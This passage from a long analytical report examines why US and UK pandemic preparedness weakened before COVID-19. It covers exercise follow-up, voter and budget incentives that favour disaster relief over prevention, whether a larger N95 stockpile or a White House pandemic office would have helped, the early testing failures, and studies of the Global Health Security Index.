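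Hallett finds that Britain was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, let alone COVID-19, although many people there and abroad had considered it one of the best prepared countries in the world. The causes included competing demands on staff, excessive bureaucracy, rapid turnover of officials and too little openness. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020.

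### Who checked the repairs

American agencies held many exercises but did not routinely compare the results. GAO's 2021 analysis found long-standing problems, including in coordination, information and planning. Chris Currie of GAO says in Good Morning America's *Government watchdog group warned of 'fragmented' response to a pandemic in 2018* that action to close such gaps often does not happen and "isn't tracked later on down the road".

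In 2021 GAO made the same four recommendations to each of four departments. One was to use the Biodefense Steering Committee, the Cabinet-level group set up in 2018, to review exercise results regularly, look for root causes and say which agency should fix them. GAO later closed all sixteen recommendations as "no longer valid", although nobody had carried them out. The 2022 biodefense strategy had abolished the committee and its coordination team without transferring their duties. After that, the White House led the work itself, and by mid-2025 its pandemic office had no staff.

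Hallett recommends a stricter timetable, under which the four governments of the United Kingdom would hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise, and publish an action plan within six months showing who will do what. Had these rules applied to Crimson Contagion, the report would have come out by mid-November 2019 and the action plan by mid-February 2020, too late to repair the gaps before COVID-19. But the timetable would have exposed the lack of progress after Cygnus by the spring of 2017.

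The inquiry's own recommendations met some of the same resistance. Ministers broadly accepted the report but avoided creating an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In its response, the UK government promised to monitor its own commitments.

### The playbook of 2016

The Obama administration also left its successors written instructions, the "Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats and Biological Incidents". The playbook became well known during the pandemic, mostly because the next administration seemed not to have used it. In *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team*, Benen (2026) repeats a Politico report that Trump's staff were briefed on the playbook in their first year and that it was then "thrown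 onto a shelf". Benen adds that they largely ignored a presentation during the transition about a deadly viral outbreak. Benen is a political commentator and does not give the administration's side.

The Trump administration did have pandemic plans. Officials said in 2020 that newer plans had replaced the playbook, and HHS had based Crimson Contagion on two of these newer plans, a January 2017 annex on biological incidents and a Pandemic Crisis Action Plan from January 2018.

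But the exercise also showed that these plans were a poor replacement. Neither adequately explained how the government would organise itself when HHS was in the lead, which caused much of the confusion in August 2019. White House staff have to settle such questions, and the playbook was written for them, but the directorate most likely to know it had been dissolved by then. It is uncertain whether opening the playbook in January 2020 would have helped. Although a checklist could not have produced masks, it might have led someone to ask about them a few weeks sooner.

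### Planning for influenza and deliberate attack

Even if agencies had carried out every recommendation, they would still have prepared mainly for a different disease. For almost two decades, most federal exercises dealt with influenza, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, while the stockpile's plans covered mainly influenza and deliberate attack. Planners assumed that doctors could recognise pandemic influenza by its symptoms, so they did not plan for diagnostic testing. But people without symptoms could spread COVID-19, and only a test could identify them. The stockpile had far too few testing supplies when the pandemic began.

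The Crimson Contagion scenario was also easier than COVID-19 because a common class of antiviral drugs worked against the imaginary virus, and the government already had older H7N9 vaccines that could serve as a first dose. In early 2020 there was no vaccine for the new coronavirus, not even a poorly matched one.

Influenza was a sensible main concern. The inspector general notes that it accounted for most American disease outbreaks since 1900, and many of the preparations, such as buying masks and finding extra hospital beds, are useful against other respiratory diseases. But there had also been warnings about coronaviruses. SARS spread internationally in 2003, and MERS broke out in South Korea in 2015. In 2017 the World Health Organization listed both viruses as urgent research priorities, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen.

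Britain rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, in Exercise Alice. In the scenario, three patients arrived in hospital with MERS, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing on the South Korean response and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation at home. The health department assigned none of the actions to anyone. It made partial progress on some, but never completed the briefing or the quarantine plan.

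Cygnus, eight months later, simulated a much larger epidemic, but only of influenza. It began in the seventh week, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Britain had now held exercises for a small coronavirus outbreak and an enormous influenza pandemic, but Hallett found that nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two together and asked how to slow a new disease across the whole country. No exercise before 2020 included mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the inquiry concluded the government had prepared for the "wrong" pandemic.

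Keeping a national testing system ready for a disease that might never come would have been expensive. Hallett accepts this but thinks it would have been worthwhile, given the cost of building one from scratch during the pandemic. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. A written plan for expanding testing, which was recommended after Exercise Alice, would have cost very little.

### What the exercises did improve

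Some of the planning for influenza proved useful against COVID-19. The stockpile had a plan to distribute influenza supplies to every jurisdiction in three phases, according to population. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that ASPR based its March 2020 shipments on that plan.

Officials also got to know one another through Crimson Contagion. HHS reports that its staff worked closely with FEMA's, and that liaison officers were critical in both agencies' operations centres. Senior officials practised meeting remotely. States tested their own plans and found that closing schools was much harder than they had thought, partly because some children depended on school for hot meals. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week. All of this was relevant by the following March, although it is hard to show how much difference it made. The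 contacts were certainly incomplete, even between ASPR and its own stockpile staff.

In Britain, the readiness board completed some of its work on managing large numbers of deaths. It also completed a draft emergency bill, which gave officials a starting point for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Hallett acknowledges that exercises are costly and can distract ministers from more urgent matters, but still judges them worth holding.

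Most of these improvements needed little money, and the participants could make them mostly on their own. A few officials and lawyers can draft a bill, for example. But expanding care for elderly people or moving mask production back to the United States takes years of spending, and the people who must approve it may not have attended the exercise.

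## Why elections and budgets favour disaster response over prevention

Both parties built pandemic programmes and both let them weaken, so the failings of particular officials cannot explain the whole record. The programmes weakened partly because the benefits of prevention are rare and hard to see, while the people who fund it face an election every few years and a new budget every year.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and causes $20 billion in losses, and a programme costing $100 million a year would halve those losses. On average the programme saves

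0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million a year,

which is twice its cost. But the chance that a four-year presidential term passes without the disaster is 0.98^4, or about 92 percent. Even a president who serves eight years has an 85 percent chance of leaving office with nothing to show for the money.

Even when the disaster comes, the programme may look like a failure. Voters see $10 billion in damage, and nobody can show them the other $10 billion that the programme prevented. A president who cancels the programme saves $400 million over a term and will probably never be blamed for the decision.

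A capable official can also neglect prevention. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models an official whose actions the public cannot see, so the public judges the official's ability by results. If the crisis is rare enough, the official works on things that improve ordinary years instead of on prevention, even when the possible catastrophe is bad enough to make prevention worthwhile for the public. This incentive may have weakened the White House pandemic office as much as the professional blind spot that Bernard described.

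### How Americans voted after disasters

The best-known evidence on voters comes from American county data. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up disaster damage, federal relief spending and federal preparedness spending over the three years before each election. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, training for firefighters and planning for hurricanes. In simplified form, they estimated

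vote = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote,

where "vote" is the share won by the president's party and spending is the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes national swings.

Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. The estimate for b was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them, so some of the apparent effect of relief may reflect where the money went, although the model controls for the previous vote.

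Federal spending followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices. Relief rose from $5.00 per person before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election, while preparedness fell from $1.41 to $0.53. If firefighting grants are included, preparedness spending instead rose to $3.55 per person. Those grants grew sharply after the September 11 attacks.

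Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters did not reward preparedness spending. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main reason. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. The clearest difference was that relief payments to individuals won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending also went to whole communities, so voters may be responding to who gets the money as much as to whether it is spent before or after the disaster.

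Their estimate of what preparedness is worth takes two steps. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles reduced damage by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections, so this saved about $49.4 million. The increase cost about $6.7 million, which gives

$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

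of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than that, so Healy and Malhotra added up the benefits of later cycles, assuming 4 percent annual interest and 6 percent annual depreciation, and reached a total of about $15.

That figure is much less precise than it looks on its own. Statistical error in the first step implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27, which leaves out any uncertainty about interest or depreciation. Even the low end would justify the spending. But the estimate covers natural disasters, so it is a poor guide to the value of masks or a White House adviser. The only HHS money in the data came from the department's public health emergency fund. Healy and Malhotra counted that fund as relief, although by 2019 it was paying for the hospital preparedness grant.

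Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, shows how disasters can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006 Californians voted for $4.1 billion in flood control bonds, years after experts had started warning about the state's levees. In New Orleans, 30 percent of residents surveyed in late 2006 named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. Katrina also weakens the rule that voters reward relief spending, because the government spent more than $94.8 billion on the Gulf Coast and the president's party still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008.

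Studies in other countries give mixed results. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, found that relief spending had no effect on the incumbent's vote share. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reviews earlier research and reports that voters in Brazil rewarded the president's party for relief and, less reliably, for drought preparedness.

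Voters may not reward even the response to a pandemic. *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant* (Acharya, Gerring and Reeves, 2021) reports survey experiments from India, the United Kingdom and the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Voters seemed unlikely to reward or punish politicians for how they had handled the pandemic, and a second American survey three weeks before the 2020 election gave similar results. People blamed the government for letting the virus spread, but support for the incumbent did not change.

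### Prevention that looks like waste

Voters can have sensible reasons to distrust prevention spending, although Healy and Malhotra called them myopic. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention but re-elect them anyway, and would punish a politician who spent more.

The result depends on what voters know. In the model, as Hartmann explains, they can see what a politician spent on prevention, whether a disaster happened and what relief followed. They don't know how likely a disaster was or whether the politician is corrupt. Corrupt politicians in the model fund prevention even when it is useless, because they can profit from the projects.

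A hypothetical example shows why this makes voters suspicious of prevention spending. Suppose that 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt and always spend on prevention, while the other 80 are honest and spend only when the risk is high, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, 20 corrupt and 20 honest politicians then spend, so a voter who sees a politician spend on prevention should put the chance of corruption at 50 percent. A politician who doesn't spend is certainly honest. Honest politicians who see a real danger therefore have a reason not to spend, and if some of them don't, voters have even more reason to suspect those who do.

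In this model, telling voters that prevention is usually good value does little to help. They need to know whether a particular project is good value, and they cannot trust the politician who wants to fund it to tell them.

The assumptions fit pandemic preparedness only partly. Few voters can have known what the NSC's global health security directorate did, so voters could hardly have blamed anyone for its budget. They also could not judge the risk of an epidemic. A voter who heard only that $1.7 billion had gone to four products from one manufacturer might well have suspected waste or corruption, although officials had serious reasons for buying them.

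A laboratory experiment supports the idea that people respond to a leader's incentives. In Andrews, Delton and Kline's *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), players acting as citizens could pay to prevent a simulated disaster, and a leader who knew the true cost could exaggerate it. Citizens trusted the leader less and paid less when the leader could keep some of the surplus. The players were thirty students in groups of five, according to UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is among real voters. Andrews suggests that governments could earn more trust by committing the money to a definite plan in advance.

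Hartmann's own experiment suggests that doubts about competence explain voters' preference for relief better than doubts about honesty do. In 2018, 810 people in 36 villages in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament. They gave more credit for work on relief than for work on a preparedness plan. But when they learned that the plan had limited the damage, they valued that result about as much as a donation of relief funds to the village. Information about corruption did not change how they judged preparedness work, although Gailmard and Patty's explanation suggests it would. The villagers may have given preparedness work less credit because they had seen too few plans succeed.

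In the experiment, though, respondents learned for certain that the plan had worked. Real voters rarely have that certainty, and even specialists disagree about whether a pandemic office worked.

### What people choose when they know the facts

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) present the strongest challenge to the idea that voters are short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the opposite. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

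The survey then described a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Compared with a governor who had not increased spending, the one who paid for prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as the one who paid for relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

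People may be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, so Gilens and colleagues also examined 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention slightly below the overall rate, so the comparison shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

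These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. The county data record how people voted when most probably knew little about preparedness spending, whereas survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done. Together, the two studies suggest that many voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but they hear little about an office that prepares quietly for epidemics.

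Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Politicians who believe this have little reason to advertise prevention work, so voters continue to hear mostly about relief.

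Short, who co-wrote the survey, tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is bipartisan, clearly explained and not wasteful (Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026)). Those conditions are demanding, and the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model cannot rule out waste.

Explaining costs and benefits seems to help build public support for preparedness. In an online survey of 2,618 Americans, Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked about an imaginary dam that would prevent $20 million in flood damage. The stated cost was $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, depending on the respondent. Support varied with the cost and, in a second experiment, with information about how well preparedness works. People who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than others, but patient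 people were. So the spending that follows a scare may happen more because politicians and journalists are briefly paying attention than because victims have learned a lesson.

The general public also loses some interest over time. Between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, as COVID-19 receded, average support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, while support for spending more on relief fell by 3.0. Prevention was still the clear priority in 2023.

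### Why budgets add to the problem

Congress usually funds preparedness one year at a time, which makes fading attention matter more than it would if funding lasted decades. In the invented example, cutting the programme for a year frees $100 million immediately, and there is a 98 percent chance that no disaster will follow that year. The budget committee can make the same argument every year. Even if the programme has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a cut each year, its chance of avoiding one for twenty years in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent.

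Annual budgets let Congress stop paying for things that no longer work. But they suit preparedness programs badly, because a single year provides little evidence about whether preparedness works. They also make it risky for a health department to hire permanent staff with a federal grant that might shrink the following year.

Funding for disaster response faces less competition than funding for prevention. Budget limits applied to routine disease monitoring but not to the Ebola money, so Congress could more easily spend billions after an outbreak than add a much smaller sum beforehand.

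Emergency money then runs out, often just when people have stopped worrying, and a request to continue the same work with regular funds looks like a spending increase. Masks in the stockpile went unreplaced partly for this reason, but Congress did replace some of the expiring Ebola money, so losing the funding is not inevitable.

Suppliers can protect some programmes from these pressures. A company that sells mainly to the government has a strong reason to lobby for repeat orders, and such lobbying favours existing products over undeveloped ones. Lobbying may not have caused the stockpile's heavy spending on anthrax and smallpox, but that spending gave the companies that received it a strong reason to defend it. Mask manufacturers also lobbied for restocking, but they had other customers and could stay in business without the government's orders.

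No company sells coordination, so nobody loses a contract when the White House merges two directorates, and the few people who lose their posts are usually not free to campaign about it. Hospitals and health departments are better able to defend their funding, because they exist in every congressional district and can tell their representatives what a cut would do. That probably helps explain why Congress has repeatedly refused to end the hospital grant while the White House office has come and gone.

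### When a decline makes sense

Some of the decline may have been reasonable. Money spent on preparedness cannot pay for cancer screening or road repairs. The programme in the invented example returns $2 for every dollar, so a government with a limited budget should cut it if something else returns $3. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that they do not know the best balance between preparedness and relief. Their $15 estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably return less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.

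A budget can also be too high at its peak. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the attacks of September 11 may have led to excessive spending on airline security because voters paid so much attention to it. If the anthrax letters had a similar effect on public health grants, part of the later fall in those grants was a correction.

Closing an office may even improve coordination if its duties overlap with those of other offices. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, points out that the 2006 preparedness law created an office in HHS to coordinate the federal response to a pandemic, although CDC already had the authority to do so. The surgeon general and the health secretary have separate powers to stop the spread of disease. This is a fair argument for merging offices within HHS, but it applies less well to the White House directorate, which was meant to settle disputes among bodies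 with overlapping powers.

A more subtle argument is that a quiet period is itself evidence of lower risk. This is true, but the evidence builds up slowly. The programme in the example pays for itself only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 percent. Suppose officials think the chance is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.5 percent, an average of 1.25 percent. Ten quiet years are more likely if the lower figure is right (0.995^10 ≈ 0.95) than if the higher one is (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). The officials should therefore now give the higher figure a probability of

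0.82 / (0.82 + 0.95) ≈ 46 percent,

and their average estimate falls only to about 1.19 percent. On these assumptions, it would take some 46 quiet years to bring the estimate below 1 percent and justify closing the programme. A budget committee that loses interest after five years is reacting far more strongly than the evidence warrants. Officials who started with a lower estimate of the risk could reasonably close the programme sooner.

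The years before COVID-19 were not especially quiet for epidemics. H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all appeared or spread widely in the decade after the government bought its masks. The United States had no repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters, yet the stockpile kept spending on anthrax. If officials had been adjusting their budgets to the disasters that did and didn't happen, they would probably have moved some money from anthrax to epidemics.

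A government can only make a sensible cut if someone compares the savings with what would be lost. HHS made that comparison when it put smallpox vaccine ahead of masks, whether or not it chose correctly. Nobody had to make it when inflation reduced the real value of grants to health departments.

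## Whether the lost capacity made COVID-19 worse

The decline in preparedness is a useful warning only if it did harm, and the disaster that followed does not prove that it did. Some of what went wrong in early 2020 would have gone wrong even with a full stockpile and a well-staffed White House office. Whether the decline did harm is fairly clear for masks and much less clear for the White House office. The testing failures are harder to blame on the decline, because the agencies responsible had never closed.

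### What 100 million respirators would have covered

Estimates of how many N95 respirators the country needed vary widely, mostly because they cover different periods and users. In the best-known estimate, Robert Kadlec told senators on 3 March 2020 that a severe pandemic would take 3.5 billion (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2020). That figure assumes a pandemic of at least a year, according to a House Energy and Commerce Committee fact sheet (2020). HSToday reported his shorter-term estimate that health care might need several hundred million to a billion in six months, compared with about 35 million in a normal year. At the low end, *Estimated number of N95 respirators needed for healthcare workers in acute-care hospitals* (Wedlock, O'Shea and colleagues, 2021) cites a demand of 140 million over 90 days of peak use.

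Members of Congress repeated that the country had about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks it needed. The Daily Beast reported that HHS had reached that figure by counting surgical masks together with N95s. The N95s alone came to less than 0.4 percent of the number needed.

The table converts each estimate into a daily rate. It compares the 12.6 million respirators in the stockpile with a restocked reserve of 100 million, the amount HHS had set out to buy in 2006.

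| Estimated need | Per day | 12.6 million would last | 100 million would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million in 90 days | 1.6 million | 8 days | 64 days |
| 300 million in 90 days (later federal goal) | 3.3 million | 4 days | 30 days |
| 1 billion in six months | 5.5 million | 2 days | 18 days |
| 3.5 billion in a year | 9.6 million | 1 day | 10 days |

These figures assume the stockpile was the only supplier. Hospitals were still buying some masks themselves, so either reserve would have stretched further than the table suggests.

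Reuse would have made a reserve of 100 million respirators last even longer. Wedlock and colleagues modelled how many respirators American hospitals would need to care for COVID-19 patients, assuming that staff had ten encounters a day with each patient. If 20 percent of the population caught the virus and staff threw each respirator away after one encounter, hospitals would need about 344 million. Using each one five times would cut that to about 69 million, which the reserve could have covered. Even if only 5 percent of the population caught the virus, hospitals would need 17.4 million respirators with the same reuse, more than the actual reserve held. The model leaves out nursing homes, ambulance crews and clinics, and its margins of error are wide.

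A larger reserve would mainly have delayed shortages. According to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the government signed no large contracts for protective equipment until 21 March. Five manufacturers were to supply 598 million N95s, but deliveries began only in May, and less than 2 percent of the total arrived that month. Counting from the first large shipment on 11 March, 100 million respirators would have lasted until about 10 April at the federal rate, or mid-May at the lowest rate in the table. Hospitals would probably still have run short unless the government had also ordered earlier.

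The stockpile distributed masks to states by population, which would have wasted part of the benefit because the epidemic was concentrated in a few places. New Jersey received less than 5 percent of the N95s it requested in March, while North Dakota received over 73,000 without asking for any. Under the same rule, a reserve eight times as large would still have met less than 40 percent of New Jersey's request. States may have asked for more than they needed, but New Jersey certainly needed masks more than North Dakota did.

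The failure to replace the masks almost certainly made the shortage worse. By late March some health workers were reusing N95s or wearing garbage bags, and more masks would probably have protected some of them from infection. The number of lives that more masks would have saved is unknown, because none of these estimates relates mask supply to deaths.

### January and February 2020

No one has directly tested Beth Cameron's claim that the country lost time without a pandemic directorate, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But the record of what officials knew, and when, narrows the possibilities. The dates below come from the Senate committee's report, which draws on more than 90 interviews and briefings. Many of the officials interviewed had an interest in defending their own conduct.

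| Date | What officials learned or decided |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | CDC reads a public notice about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 3 January 2020 | Alex Azar, the health secretary, has HHS notify the NSC |
| 14 January | The NSC begins daily meetings of officials from several agencies |
| 18 January | Azar tells the president that the virus could become a serious threat |
| 21 January | The United States confirms its first case |
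| 29 January | The White House announces a task force with Azar as chair |
| 31 January | Azar declares a public health emergency and announces limits on travel from China |
| Early February | Azar tells the White House budget office that the response needs a large emergency appropriation |
| 9 February | A Veterans Affairs official warns colleagues that the virus is deadlier than H1N1 and that the country is a "couple of weeks" behind China |
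| 24 February | The White House asks Congress for emergency money |
| 26 February | Vice President Mike Pence takes over the response |
| 16 March | The administration makes its first broad attempt to slow the spread nationwide |

Cameron had compared the directorate to a smoke alarm, but the White House was warned in January without it. The NSC heard about the virus within days of when CDC did. In late January, Chinese scientists told Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, that the virus was spreading out of control and that about half of the cases involved spread without symptoms. They told him "don't think 2003, think 1918", meaning the influenza pandemic and not SARS. The president heard this immediately. The head of a directorate would have ranked below Pottinger and could hardly have given a stronger warning.

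The evidence from February supports Cameron better. Pottinger supported moving the response from the NSC's meetings to the task force because he wanted someone more senior than an assistant secretary in charge. But Kyle McGowan, then CDC's chief of staff, told the committee that specialists could debate at the NSC meetings and send recommendations upwards, whereas the HHS-led meetings were mostly used to announce what others had already decided. Anne Schuchat, CDC's principal deputy director, recalled that work on evacuation flights and airports took up early February, making it hard to focus on supplies or on slowing the spread at home. The first list of task force members mistakenly omitted Kadlec, who oversaw the stockpile.

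Agencies also had contradictory information. In mid-February HHS saw "no known immediate problems" with medical supply chains. A week earlier, a State Department memorandum had described a large manufacturer that could make only a tenth of its protective gowns and suits because its fabric came from Wuhan. Another federal report from around the same time recorded that 96 percent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. Coordinating staff ordinarily reconcile such reports, and a few full-time specialists in the White House might well have done so.

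They would still have depended on the agencies' judgement of the danger, which was often poor. CDC told the public throughout January and February that the risk was low, and the Department of Homeland Security rated the immediate risk as low until 28 February. Roll Call said the lack of a senior biodefense official reporting directly to the president "almost certainly" contributed to Trump's early dismissal of the threat. That seems too strong, because Pottinger's warning had reached him.

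Even a small gain in time could have mattered, because epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that infections double every four days. A government that acts a week earlier then faces an epidemic smaller by a factor of

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4.

Some of the avoided infections would only have been delayed, but the delay would have given hospitals time to prepare. Nobody has shown that the directorate would have sped up the response by even a day. A dedicated staff would more likely than not have improved the work done in February. Any claim about whether the president would then have acted sooner is close to a guess, as is any estimate of the deaths caused by the closure.

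### The test that failed

CDC developed a test for the virus quickly, but at first every sample had to go to Atlanta, and results took several days. In early February the agency sent test kits to public health laboratories so they could test samples themselves. Many laboratories found that the kits gave unreliable results on control samples containing no virus. The Senate committee found that the failure delayed testing by at least three weeks and that CDC officials still disagreed about its cause. The main possible causes are contamination during manufacture and a flaw in the test's design.

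Federal rules delayed testing by other laboratories that could have filled the gap. Hospital and university laboratories ordinarily used tests they had developed themselves without asking the FDA first. Once HHS had declared an emergency, the FDA required them to obtain an emergency authorisation. This procedure is meant to get new products to patients faster, but here it slowed laboratories down. They had to wait for authorisation until 29 February, when the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before receiving it.

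CDC also restricted who could be tested. Until 27 February it generally tested only people who had been to China or had met a confirmed patient, although data from early February showed that most cases outside China did not involve travel there. By the end of the month CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people, while tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus. Officials relied on public health laboratories, which are not designed to process many samples, and did little to involve private companies until late February. By April commercial laboratories were doing more than 80 percent of the country's testing.

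The shortage of tests may have been the most damaging failure of the early response. Natasha Bajema, a former biodefense official at the Defense Department, told Roll Call that with enough tests the country might have avoided such extreme isolation measures and had an experience closer to South Korea's. That is plausible, though South Korea differed in other ways.

But the testing failure is weak evidence that closing the office or failing to replace the masks did harm. CDC and the FDA had staff, money and legal powers, and both answered to Azar, so fixing the problem did not require coordinating rival departments. A White House directorate might have noticed the delay sooner and complained about it, as Cameron suggested, but it could not have repaired the kits.

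The country had also never built the capacity for large-scale testing. CDC signed an agreement with laboratory associations in 2018 to improve cooperation in emergencies, but GAO later found that the agreement had no material effect on testing capacity. The lack of tests very likely made the epidemic worse, but the 2018 reorganisation probably had little to do with that lack.

### Staff in China and at home

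CDC's reduced staff in China probably made less difference than critics suggested in 2020. Robert Redfield, CDC's director, offered to send a team in January, and the Chinese government did not officially acknowledge American offers of help until January 29. Redfield believed that the head of China's own disease control agency had learned of the outbreak no earlier than he did. If that is right, Americans with friends at the agency would not have learned much more from them, although contacts in Wuhan's hospitals might have told them more.

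The effect of staff losses in American health departments is harder to judge. Departments with fewer people could trace fewer contacts, but in February there were so few tests that they had hardly any confirmed cases to trace. The losses must have mattered more from March onwards. Old technology also slowed the departments, and several states were entering data by hand and sending it by fax. In 2006 Congress had told HHS to build a national network to share such information in nearly real time. HHS never finished it, so this was another capacity the country had never had.

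### The country that ranked first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, and on their health systems, international commitments, and political and social conditions. The United States ranked first. Cameron, whose old directorate had closed 17 months earlier, helped write the index. By the end of March 2020 the United States had reported more COVID-19 cases than any other country.

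Early studies suggested that the index was useless or even misleading. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak correlation between higher scores and more recorded deaths per person. The result depended heavily on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores were correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic, showed no correlation by the end of 2020, and were correlated with fewer deaths by July 2021.

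Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) carried out a much larger study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. They analyzed the infection rate separately from the share of infected people who died. They adjusted both for conditions governments cannot easily change, such as the season, altitude and age of the population, and for some health risks. Then they compared the adjusted rates with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. Neither the index nor its components had a meaningful association with either outcome.

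Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut global infections by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13 percent. Whether it is causal is very uncertain. Some of the trust surveys date from the pandemic, so a good response may have produced some of the trust. The factors in the first adjustment also left 61 percent of the variation in infections unexplained.

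Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable result. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number, because countries with poor testing miss many COVID-19 deaths. For each of 183 countries they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × people of that age).

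A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as it would have had if its people had died at American rates for their ages. Before this age adjustment, countries with higher scores had slightly higher mortality, though the correlation of 0.11 could be due to chance. After the adjustment, they had lower mortality (a correlation of −0.39). With national income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

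The two studies took most of their data from the same research centre, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, so their results differ largely because they measured different things. A well-prepared country might have slightly fewer infections and slightly fewer deaths per infection, with both differences too small to stand out, but clearly fewer deaths overall. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more factors, including smoking and air pollution, which may have removed some of the benefit of good public health from their results.

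However, Ledesma and colleagues' result disappeared when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which less prepared countries tend to undercount. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea that better prepared countries keep better records. But where records are missing, any estimate depends on a model, and it is uncomfortable that the choice of model determines the result. Some of the 2023 study's authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the GHS Index website.

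In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 countries and found that those with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The association was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, and in most years it was not significant in either group. Much of the apparent benefit of preparedness may therefore come from being a rich country with strong institutions.

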